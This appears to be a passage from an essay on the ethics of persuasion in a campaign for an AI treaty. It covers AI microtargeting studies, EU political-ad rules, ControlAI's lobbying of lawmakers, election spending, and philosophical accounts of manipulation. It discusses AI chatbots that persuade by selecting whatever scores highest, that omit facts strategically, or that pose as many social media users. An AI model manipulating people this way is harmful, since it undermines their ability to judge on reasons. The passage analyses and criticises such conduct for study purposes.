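The benefit of targeting also depends on the kind of data available. Tappin and colleagues had results from thousands of earlier viewers showing which advertisements worked on Democrats and which on Republicans, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what a Democrat would like without such results. A campaign with real test results is therefore much more likely to gain something from targeting than one that only gives an AI model a list of traits.

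Researchers also measured different outcomes, and people may like an advertisement that sounds like them without changing their minds. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, sensing was associated with a 0.57-point shift in opinion across all the conversations, much less than the 1.42-point rise in how persuasive people found the chatbot before they knew about it. Personality matching may also work better for products such as phones than for politics, but that difference can't explain everything, because *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to personality.

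A campaign with one good message will probably gain very little by having AI rewrite it for each person. It could gain more, at least on some issues, by choosing which of several tested messages to send each person based on one relevant trait.

### What 0.43 points means

An average gain of 0.43 points measures how far opinions moved, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Suppose a million people have opinions about the treaty spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all of them talk to a chatbot. If personalisation moves each of them an extra 0.43 points, about 4,300 more people end up on the treaty's side of the midpoint, which could decide a very close referendum. If only one person in a thousand talks to the chatbot, as in the earlier example, the gain is about four people. The gain would be larger if many people were close to the midpoint and smaller if most had already made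 up their minds, and some of it would fade before the vote.

The gain is also only about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation achieved. People worried about AI persuasion should therefore worry mostly about chatbots that know nothing about their users. But the models were given ordinary facts and opinions, so we can't infer what would happen if a model knew a person's worst fear or had talked to them every day for a year.

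### Three letters to the same voter

Even if tailoring rarely works well, campaigners need to know when it is fair. Suppose a voter is a hospital pharmacist and a devout Christian, and has panic attacks about his children's safety. A campaigner could write him three different letters, one based on each of these facts.

In the first, she compares the treaty to drug approval. A company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and the treaty would require the same for the most powerful AI. The comparison puts her own argument in terms he already understands, which should help him judge the treaty, provided she also tells him where the comparison fails. Drug regulators have established ways to test a medicine, and he is well placed to see why it matters that nobody has an agreed test for whether a very powerful AI is safe.

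In the second, she argues that people shouldn't try to create minds greater than their own, because that is to take the place of God. She is an atheist, so under Dowding's rule she should instead give the reasons that convinced her. But as with the retired officer, she can be honest by saying that the religious argument isn't her own reason. If she writes "as people of faith, we", she is lying to him. She is also guessing what his faith implies. Other Christians might think that God gave people their talents to use, and he may resent a stranger telling him what his religion requires.

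She writes the third letter after buying data showing that he searches for help with panic attacks late at night. It arrives by email at midnight, describes his children's last hours, and says he has until morning to sign. Every factual claim in it might be true. But she has picked the time, subject and deadline to reach him when he is least able to think, so she is interfering with how he responds to reasons. The letter would lose much of its force if she added, "We are sending this now because we know you have panic attacks."

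In the third letter, she could fairly take his anxiety into account if he had told her about it himself. She could then leave out the frightening details, explain what people are doing about the risk, and tell him there is no hurry. Matz and colleagues left neuroticism out of their iPhone experiments because calm messages appeal to anxious and relaxed people alike. A gentler letter might therefore be just as persuasive to other readers.

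### Consent, and telling people different things

The campaigner also needs to consider how she learned these things. If the voter mentioned his job while talking to her, he can hardly complain that she remembered it, but he never agreed to let her know about his panic attacks. He may have accepted a website's terms years ago, but letting a company store his searches is different from letting a campaign use them to work out his weaknesses. Inferences are especially hard to consent to, because people don't know in advance what others might infer.

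Telling people about the targeting is better than hiding it, but it may not change how they respond. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to personality and found that the advertisements kept a persuasive advantage. When Matz and colleagues told people how the iPhone advertisements were made, their preference for the matching ones also largely remained.

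This may be because people can't resist a well-targeted message even when they know it is targeted, or because they know someone chose it for them and still think it is a good one, as the pharmacist might with the first letter. On the hidden-influence account, the second case isn't manipulation. But a warning that a message is targeted doesn't tell people which weakness it targets, so a campaigner can't make the third letter acceptable by adding a general notice.

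A campaign can also treat each person fairly and still mislead the public. It might tell business owners that the treaty would be a short pause, and tell workers that it would protect their jobs for decades. Each group may find its message reasonable, but the two can't both be true. Giving people different reasons is fine if they are compatible, so a letter about drug safety and another about national security could both be honest. The campaigner could check this by imagining all her letters side by side on a public website, and should probably change them if that would embarrass her.

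Tailored messages are harder to check when chatbots deliver them, because each person sees only their own conversation. *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science* reports that GPT-4 adjusted its answers to different user profiles much more than GPT-3.5 did, and often added a personal section on how to think about the subject. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that a chatbot's private account of a subject, with disagreements already smoothed over, is harder to inspect than a page of search results. Opponents can't answer arguments they never see, and a journalist would need thousands of transcripts to find out whether a campaign was telling different people contradictory things.

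### The European rules

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, regulates the targeting of political advertising. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as messages from parties and candidates, so it would cover paid advertisements for a law to ratify the AI treaty.

A campaign may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it meets all of these conditions:

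- The organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person himself, which rules out buying it from a broker.
- He explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The campaign doesn't profile him using especially sensitive data, such as his religion, health, ethnicity or political opinions. His consent doesn't remove this ban.

Campaigns also may not target anyone who is at least a year below voting age. When they target people, they have to explain the main criteria and say whether they used AI. Organisations can send newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to decide who gets which version. Google and Meta found the regulation so hard to comply with that they stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU.

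Suppose the campaigner emailed her three letters to a voter in the EU as targeted advertisements. The first would be legal if he had given her his occupation and agreed to this use of it. The second would be illegal because she chose him by his religion, even if she openly said that she didn't share his faith. The third would also be illegal, because she profiled him using information about his health. The law restricts which data she may use but leaves her fairly free in how she uses the rest, so she could legally use his occupation to frighten him with a misleading story about poisoned medicines.

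The rules are written for advertisements that a campaign sends to selected people, and it is less clear how they apply to a chatbot on the campaign's own website that adapts to whatever a visitor tells it. The targeting rules also cover only online advertising, so they would not apply if the campaigner printed her letters and sent them by post. General data protection law still would, and it would probably forbid her from using his searches about panic attacks without his explicit consent.

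## Messages aimed at officials

A campaigner for the treaty could also appeal directly to the legislators who would have to approve it. They are few enough for a small team to talk to each in person, and each one's vote binds thousands of people who never heard the argument.

An official has more to consider than a voter does. She may think an AI treaty is wise and still ask whether her constituents care, whether her party will object, and whether somebody will spend money to defeat her. Campaigners try to influence all of these judgements by briefing officials in private, getting constituents to write to them, and sending experts to testify before committees. They also have to win over the staff, who decide which meetings take place and often summarise the arguments for their bosses. Election money gives officials something to hope for or fear regardless of a proposal's merits.

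### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has described its methods in unusual detail. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the group between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She wrote to many of them without an introduction and kept writing until they answered.

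Most of the parliamentarians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and their staff knew slightly more but had no time to research it. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several offices told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

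One policy adviser who briefs parliamentarians advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an unknown adviser lacks the authority to convince them. Instead, she hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets the parliamentarian read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. Then she explains that developers grow AI systems from data and don't fully understand how they work. She says engineers have to show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before anyone uses it, and asks why AI should be different. She also brings opinion polls and press cuttings. She tests new arguments on staffers, who are more candid than their bosses about what doesn't work.

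Most of this is ordinary, open advocacy, and García Martínez tells other campaigners not to hide a belief that humanity could go extinct. The weakest part is the opening, which relies on a one-sided appeal to authority, a tactic the National Research Council placed close to deception. García Martínez has a reply for parliamentarians who suspect that chief executives are exaggerating to attract investment, but she doesn't suggest mentioning scientists who think extinction is unlikely. An anonymous *Cheat Sheet* for American volunteers has the same problem. Its list of "key stats to drop" includes a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive. A legislator who hears only that figure won't learn that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

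### What the lawmakers signed

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support a short public statement. The statement, as given in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

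The statement contains no call for a ban or a treaty. Its sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a peer who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it honestly. Describing the signatories as lawmakers who recognise an extinction risk therefore goes a little further than the text does.

In García Martínez's period, one in three of the lawmakers she met signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the rate later rose to about one in two, and counts 125 signatories by May 2026 from more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 7% of MPs had signed. About three full-time staff did most of the work. The article discloses that lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

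The article finds that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast compared with eight other British campaigns. For example, Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to sign up 246. But ControlAI asked them to sign a general statement, which is easier than backing a particular bill, as Zero Hour requested. There is also no control group. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk may be more sympathetic than those who ignore the emails, and nobody asked them about their beliefs before and after the meeting.

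In the United States, ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of them seem to have been staff. lgonza reports briefings with 18 members in about nine months, along with staff in more than 90 offices. ControlAI also claims more than 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers.

Press reports confirm that the British supporters exist and that some have done more than sign. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support a ban and seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. It had also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that month, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek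 ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to pursue a global ban. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake, another supporter, was due in November to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

The campaign has had less success with the government, which said the bill was the wrong approach. Bills from backbenchers very rarely become law without government support. Press coverage also can't show how much of this activity ControlAI caused. The Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026 and would probably have worried some MPs even without a briefing.

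The campaign's supporters don't all want the same thing. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, defines success partly as heavy investment in Britain's own AI industry. That goal is compatible with banning superintelligence, but most people wouldn't expect it from a campaign to prevent human extinction from AI.

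### Letters and testimony

ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives, and says Americans have used them to send over 195,000 messages. In Britain, subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced five to ten signatures. That would be one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, a much lower rate than the briefings achieved per hour of staff time. Emails may still help in other ways, for example by persuading an MP to accept a meeting.

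Legislators read mail from constituents partly to find out what they think, and AI could make that much harder. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 and published the results in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). They sent about 32,000 emails on six issues, including guns and health care, to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails almost as often as to the students', with a gap of about two percentage points.

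A reply shows that a legislator's office treated the email as worth answering, but not that the legislator read it or was persuaded. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, so a campaign could now easily invent thousands of worried constituents. This would also hurt real constituents, because an office that can't tell which messages are genuine may start to ignore them all.

Testimony is easier to check because members can question a witness in front of journalists, and an opponent can read the transcript and reply. Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff and other campaigners testified. The Oxford Martin School was similarly open about its researchers' warning to MPs that Britain might lose access to the most advanced AI. It published *Oxford researchers warn Parliament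 that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), an account of what they had said.

### Does information change what officials do?

No experiment has yet tested whether a briefing about AI risk changes a legislator's vote, but researchers have tested the effect of telling legislators what their constituents think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters across New Mexico about a tax-rebate plan and gave a random half of the state's representatives their own districts' results. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

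Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to hear about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The invited mayors' towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters.

These results suggest that officials often lack useful information and will act on it, but they may apply less to an AI treaty. Reminder letters are cheap, hardly anyone opposes them, and a mayor can see within a year whether they worked. A treaty would be expensive and controversial, and even if it worked, nobody could observe the catastrophe it had prevented. The New Mexico result is probably more relevant, because a legislator who privately favours the treaty may be waiting for evidence that her voters do too.

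### Election money in 2026

Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, the network that favours light regulation, raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million of it, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's project tracking political money. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent $24.7 million and had $51.2 million left, according to the same project. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

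Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws, ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost, and later said that the spending had helped draw attention to AI. But a legislator watching from another state could reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety law can make a later campaign expensive.

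It is hard to say whether the money changed many results. An article on Rep. Lieu's House website reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won their primaries, but a group can get a record like that by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. In the general election, Stan reports, most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But these defeats are better evidence about cryptocurrency money than about AI money, because Leading the Future and Public First account for only about $62 million of that $250 million, and the Intercept found that AI super PACs had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

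Money can also influence officials without changing any result. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often.

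The prospect of political spending can also work as a threat. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and decide whom to support or oppose based on the scores. A legislator who knows about the scorecard has a reason to vote for that agenda before anyone spends money in her district. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that politicians in both parties are afraid to oppose the industry although most voters want them to. The poll behind this claim asked people what they would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, and 62% said they would stop, but the question wasn't about any law.

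The industry's critics combine lobbying with election money too. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed with Congress in July names the former congressman Chris Stewart among seven people lobbying on AI issues, including the danger of "uncontrolled superintelligence". Stewart also leads Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of Public First. Even if he never mentions elections in a meeting, a member of Congress who knows about both jobs will find it hard to separate his arguments from the group's election money.

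Lobbying budgets on this side are much smaller than election budgets. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* finds that one nonprofit lobbying Congress about superintelligence reported $130,000 across four filings. In Britain, where election spending matters less, the industry's main advantage is access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and ministers have good reasons to meet large companies. But at the department responsible for AI, industry meetings outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

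Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a September 2026 email in which OpenAI urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". That phrase doesn't specify which rules OpenAI wanted.

### What officials believe about AI

The best survey of American officials' opinions is now several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

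Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and more expected it to reduce local jobs than to add any. Republicans and Democrats differed much less about these dangers than about how to respond to them. This suggests that a Republican who opposes a new rule may already accept the risk but object to the remedy. If so, a briefing that focuses on the danger would not address the objection.

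In the survey, 52% of officials said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. But these officials run counties and towns, and most didn't expect to make such decisions soon. Members of a national legislature may be better informed, though García Martínez's experience gives little reason to assume so.

Newer evidence comes from what officials have said and signed, which overrepresents people with strong views. In 2025, 260 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Some may have cared more about their states' powers than about AI. A news report on Rep. Min's House website describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where members raised fears about AI's use in warfare,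 its energy use and its effects on the climate. Officials may well be more worried than they were in 2023, but these examples can't show by how much.

### Are officials fair targets?

Some people think it is acceptable for campaigners to push officials harder than they push voters. A legislator knows that everyone who asks for a meeting wants something from her, so Breakey's condition that the listener has no compelling reason to expect an omission is hard to meet. Her staff can check what she hears, and rival lobbyists will point out what the campaigner left out. She also has to defend her vote in public. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), for example, one parliamentarian makes the case for regulation under their own name and invites readers to reply.

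This defence is partly right, but it assumes that officials' offices have more time than most do. If an MP's four staffers spend their days on housing complaints, nobody will look up the survey of AI researchers. Public accountability applies only to the reasons an official gives in public. If a campaigner won her over with flattery, she will give a more respectable reason in her speech, and opponents will spend their time refuting an argument that never influenced her.

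Others object that even if an official accepts manipulation as part of the job, she can't accept it on behalf of the people she represents. Suppose a salesman takes a pension trustee out to expensive dinners and gets him to put the fund into a bad investment. The trustee expected a sales pitch and enjoyed the dinners, but the salesman has still wronged the pensioners, who agreed to nothing. A legislator's constituents are in a similar position, because she votes on their behalf.

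I find no good reply to this in the argument that officials expect advocacy.

 Her expectations make hard persuasion fairer to her, but they do nothing for the people she represents.

The objection is strongest when a campaigner tailors a private message to a legislator's faith, family or ambitions. Experiments on the public suggest that tailoring adds little on average, but a campaigner who has read a legislator's speeches and met her several times knows much more about her than a chatbot given a list of traits. An opponent can correct a misleading claim made in a public debate, but won't hear one made privately in the legislator's office.

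Appeals to ambition aren't always improper, though. The wish to be re-elected is one of the main reasons legislators listen to voters, and in New Mexico, accurate information about public opinion made legislators' votes more representative. It is fair to tell a legislator that 60% of her district favours a treaty if the poll is sound. Warning her that a super PAC will consider her vote when it decides which candidates to back or oppose appeals to the same ambition, but it makes her answer to donors instead of her constituents.

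### Two briefings on the treaty

Suppose the legislator in the treaty case represents a district where a factory employs 2,000 people to make advanced AI chips. The treaty would probably close the factory. She is also a devout Methodist with a new grandson, and she hopes to chair the foreign affairs committee.

In one briefing, the campaigner gives her 10% estimate, says that many researchers put the risk lower, and explains how the treaty would work and where it might fail. She mentions the factory and suggests compensation for its workers. The legislator's staff may be too busy to check the briefing, but she could publish all of it on her website, where the factory's owners, the union and rival experts could check it. In this case, the argument that officials are fair targets holds. The constituents have little to complain about, because the campaigner has given their representative the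 information needed to look after them.

In the other briefing, the campaigner doesn't mention the factory. She talks about the grandson's future, says that a Methodist can't stand by while people play God, and hints that party leaders will reward whoever takes up the treaty first. She has told another legislator, an atheist who dislikes those leaders, that the treaty would embarrass them. She couldn't publish this briefing unchanged, because each legislator would see what she had told the other, and 2,000 workers would learn that she had kept quiet about their jobs.

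The legislator might have expected some of this, and a good aide would think of the factory. But the omission would hurt her constituents, who had no chance to correct it. Leaving out the factory is a more serious fault than mentioning the grandson. A campaigner could talk about grandchildren in a published briefing without misleading anyone, and a legislator may properly care what happens to hers.

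A publishable briefing can still be wrong, and some campaigners would happily publish a misleading fact sheet. Publication only gives other people a chance to find the mistakes. Publishing the briefing also doesn't require making the whole meeting public. García Martínez found that parliamentarians valued a setting where they could ask "silly questions", and they would ask fewer if a journalist were listening. A campaigner can keep the legislator's questions private and still say nothing she would be unwilling to publish.

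### What lobbyists have to disclose

Disclosure reports on the honest briefing and the one that left out the factory could be identical. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to file reports every quarter, but they don't have to report what they said. As the July report that names Chris Stewart shows, the form covers the general issues and bills, the chambers or agencies contacted, the names of the lobbyists and any senior government jobs they have held, and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

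British rules require even less disclosure of meetings with ordinary legislators. Ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but MPs don't have to, and the register of lobbyists covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. ControlAI's staff are employees rather than consultants and mostly brief backbenchers, so most of what is known about their briefings comes from ControlAI itself.

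Neither country's rules deal specifically with AI. In the United States, an email from a registered lobbyist to a member of Congress counts as lobbying whether she or a chatbot wrote it, but the form has no place to record which of them did or what personal data she used to tailor it. The Act also generally doesn't cover efforts to get the public to write to Congress, so a campaign could use AI to draft a different letter for each of 50,000 supporters without reporting it as lobbying.

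AI might also help an organisation avoid registering at all. The Act generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of her working time for a client over three months. An employee who once needed two days a week to write to every member of Congress might now do it in two hours with an AI system. She would fall below the threshold while sending more messages, each better tailored to its reader.

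Legislators could close some of these gaps by requiring organisations to publish the written briefings they send to officials, whether a person or an AI drafted them. Opponents could then compare what a campaign had told different legislators. The rule would have to exempt ordinary constituents, who may have private reasons for writing, and it wouldn't cover anything campaigners tell legislators in person.

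## Which techniques become manipulative at superhuman skill and scale

A lobbyist who uses AI to write to every member of Congress in an afternoon may send only letters she could have written herself in a few months. If each letter would have been fair had she written it, it isn't obvious why speed or polish should make it unfair. Some people think that only the method of persuasion matters, so an acceptable technique stays acceptable whoever uses it. Others think that the persuader's power over the listener, or the number of people reached, also matters.

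### Sound arguments and skilful selection

Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini for manipulation, define rational persuasion entirely by its method, with no limit on the persuader's skill. The persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the listener free to reflect. The persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

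There is a good case that skill alone does not make persuasion manipulative, since otherwise a campaign could make its chatbot more ethical by having it argue badly. If inspectors could count the chips leaving a factory, the voter in the treaty case has the same reason to trust the treaty whether he hears this from a volunteer or from a superhumanly eloquent AI. Similarly, a good teacher changes more minds than a bad one, but we don't think she manipulates her pupils by explaining fractions clearly.

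This works best for arguments that resemble proofs, and few political arguments do. Suppose 200 true facts of about equal importance bear on the AI treaty, 80 for it and 120 against. A volunteer who knows ten of them, in the same proportion, can make only four points in its favour. A chatbot that knows all 200 can offer 25 favourable facts in one conversation, and the industry's chatbot can offer 25 unfavourable ones. Every fact is true and relevant, but the voter will reasonably take 25 in a row as a sign that the case is overwhelming.

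Someone who thinks only the method matters can reply that the fault here is the omission, and that the volunteer would also be at fault for leaving the same thing out. That seems right, but much of a superhuman persuader's skill may be in choosing what to leave out, so greater skill can make the method worse even though each sentence is acceptable on its own.

### Power over the listener

Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. We tolerate a good deal of mild deception from one another, such as a car manufacturer advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks we can live with this because we have learned to expect it and because people are roughly equal in intelligence and eloquence. A human swindler who wants someone's life savings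 usually has to lie, but an AI system might be able to get them using only carefully chosen truths.

Unequal power also affects consent. A voter who opens a campaign's chatbot agrees to hear an argument, and he assumes he can tell a good reply from a bad one. If he can't, he gets something he didn't agree to. We already accept that the same tactic can be fair to one person and unfair to another. For example, a barrister may ask an expert witness a loaded question that she shouldn't ask an eight-year-old.

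Some writers fear AI persuasion far more powerful than a skilled barrister's. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, discusses "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for influence that is irresistible yet cheap to use on huge numbers of people. Today's systems are cheap but far from irresistible. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about half of the people who initially opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to an AI.

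An argument isn't manipulative just because its audience can't check it. Most patients can't assess the evidence for a drug, but a doctor who recommends it isn't manipulating them. However, the doctor has a duty to the patient and can lose her licence, while a campaign's chatbot serves the campaign. A complete and honest explanation isn't manipulative even when it comes from a chatbot that can outargue everyone. But small faults in an argument are less tolerable when people can't check it, so such a chatbot should be held to a stricter standard than a car advertisement.

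Tarsney proposes treating an AI's statement as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Under the same proposal, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would make under those conditions. A campaign could apply this standard, which doesn't depend on whether the AI intended anything.

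For example, suppose voters rate the treaty at 40 out of 100 on average. The campaign pays a random group of them to spend a week with the best material from both sides, and the group's average rises to 46. A chatbot that moves similar voters to 50 brings them closer to their considered view of 46, from six points away to four, but one that moves them to 60 leaves them 14 points away.

Tarsney's standard for deception depends on what listeners would think after studying the question, and deliberately leaves out what is true or what they ought to believe. A system built to produce correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people go on thinking, correctly, that the vaccine is safe, and its developers would be deciding what counts as correct. The standard suits AI risk well because nobody knows the real chance of a catastrophe, but a campaign can find out what voters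 think after a week of study. Its drawback is that a chatbot that makes an honest and complete case still counts as deceptive if its listeners would have come to disagree with it. This may be tolerable as a rule for a machine, though it seems a harsh way to judge a person.

### When fair messages crowd out others

If one campaign's chatbots conduct most of the year's conversations about AI, hardly anyone will hear the case against the treaty, even though each voter may have heard a fair case for it and have nothing to complain about individually. Competition may not correct this. Tarsney points out that one party could gain a large advantage in an election just by getting a new system a few months before its rivals.

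The philosopher Marcia Baron gives some support to the idea that too much influence is itself manipulative. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, which involves trying to influence others too much, in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample. Someone keeps giving a person rational arguments about a decision she has every right to make for herself, even though she has made clear that she doesn't want them. He is trying too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her.

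Crowding out other voices seems to be this different kind of wrong. A candidate who buys every billboard in town has an unfair advantage even if all the billboards are honest. A spending limit or some space for her opponents would help, but rewording the billboards wouldn't. The same applies to a campaign whose chatbots argue fairly but are everywhere.

Scale produces manipulation when it gives people a false belief that no single message contains. Tarsney worries that language models can pose as huge numbers of people on social media. Each post about a treaty might be reasonable, but a reader who sees 500 of them will think that 500 people care. He also describes a news channel that endlessly reports true stories about crimes by members of one group, which leads viewers to think the group commits unusually many. A system that tells a million people only such stories creates that impression,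 even though a volunteer who tells one of them does not.

### Indifference to reasons

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. Manipulators needn't want to mislead anybody. They use whatever works, which is sometimes a good argument. This account explains why a system trained only to change minds is troubling.

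Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives two conditions for fair persuasion. The persuader's method must help the listener see and respond to reasons, and the persuader must be using it for that purpose, so that they would have chosen another method if it didn't help. The method can be emotional, since a photograph of a flooded village may help someone grasp a reason that a table of rainfall wouldn't. The persuader also doesn't have to care about the listener's wider goals. A company whose poster lists a medicine's real benefits isn't manipulating passers-by, even if it cares only about sales.

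Klenk prefers this to the trickery account partly because it can apply to machines. It is doubtful whether a language model intends anything, but one can still ask what function a reply has and why the system selected it. He mentions website software that tests several designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. If a design that tricks customers sells most, the software will use it, even if the owner never wanted one.

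The persuasion system from the British experiments, which sent whichever draft reply a reward model scored highest, works in much the same way. Suppose it answers the voter's worry about cheating with a clear explanation of inspections. That gives him a good reason, but the system would have sent him a story about jobs if the story had scored slightly higher, so on Klenk's account it is still manipulating him.

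That may seem too strict, since the voter got a good answer. Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still have complained about how Iago convinced him. The comparison is imperfect because Iago used bad methods throughout, while the system gave the voter a good explanation of inspections. It makes more sense to say that the voter has no complaint about this reply but has good reason not to trust the system, which will drop the explanation as soon as something else works better.

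Klenk suggests a rough way to detect indifference by comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A campaign could train a second reward model to predict how well people will understand the treaty afterwards, including the arguments against it, and use it to choose from the same drafts. If the two models choose different replies in 70 of 100 turns, the persuasive one is often sacrificing understanding to persuade. If they nearly always agree, that is reassuring about this topic and these voters, but the system might behave differently elsewhere.

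A check like this needs access to the system, because a transcript may not be enough. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an innocent reminder, depending on why the speaker said it.

He also raises a serious objection to his own account. Language models produce likely text, and revealing reasons may not be part of their function, so all of them might count as manipulative. The term "manipulative" would then be useless for telling good uses from bad ones.

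One way to avoid this is for the system to first discard every draft that is inaccurate, doesn't address what the voter said, or leaves out something he would want to know, and then pick the most persuasive of the rest. If the explanation of inspections hadn't helped him see a reason, the system would have discarded it, so the system meets Klenk's conditions even though it still selects strongly for persuasiveness. The filter would have to apply to the whole conversation, because 20 replies that are individually fair can still add up to a one-sided case.

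### Would it work as well for a false conclusion?

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, suggests a different test: whether a technique works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Alexander calls violence a "symmetric weapon" because it works equally well for both. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because the side that is right can produce better evidence. He doubts that engaging documentaries are any better than violence in this respect. A health institute can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man saved from asbestos-related cancer by research the company paid for. If both have good film-makers, he expects the films to be equally convincing.

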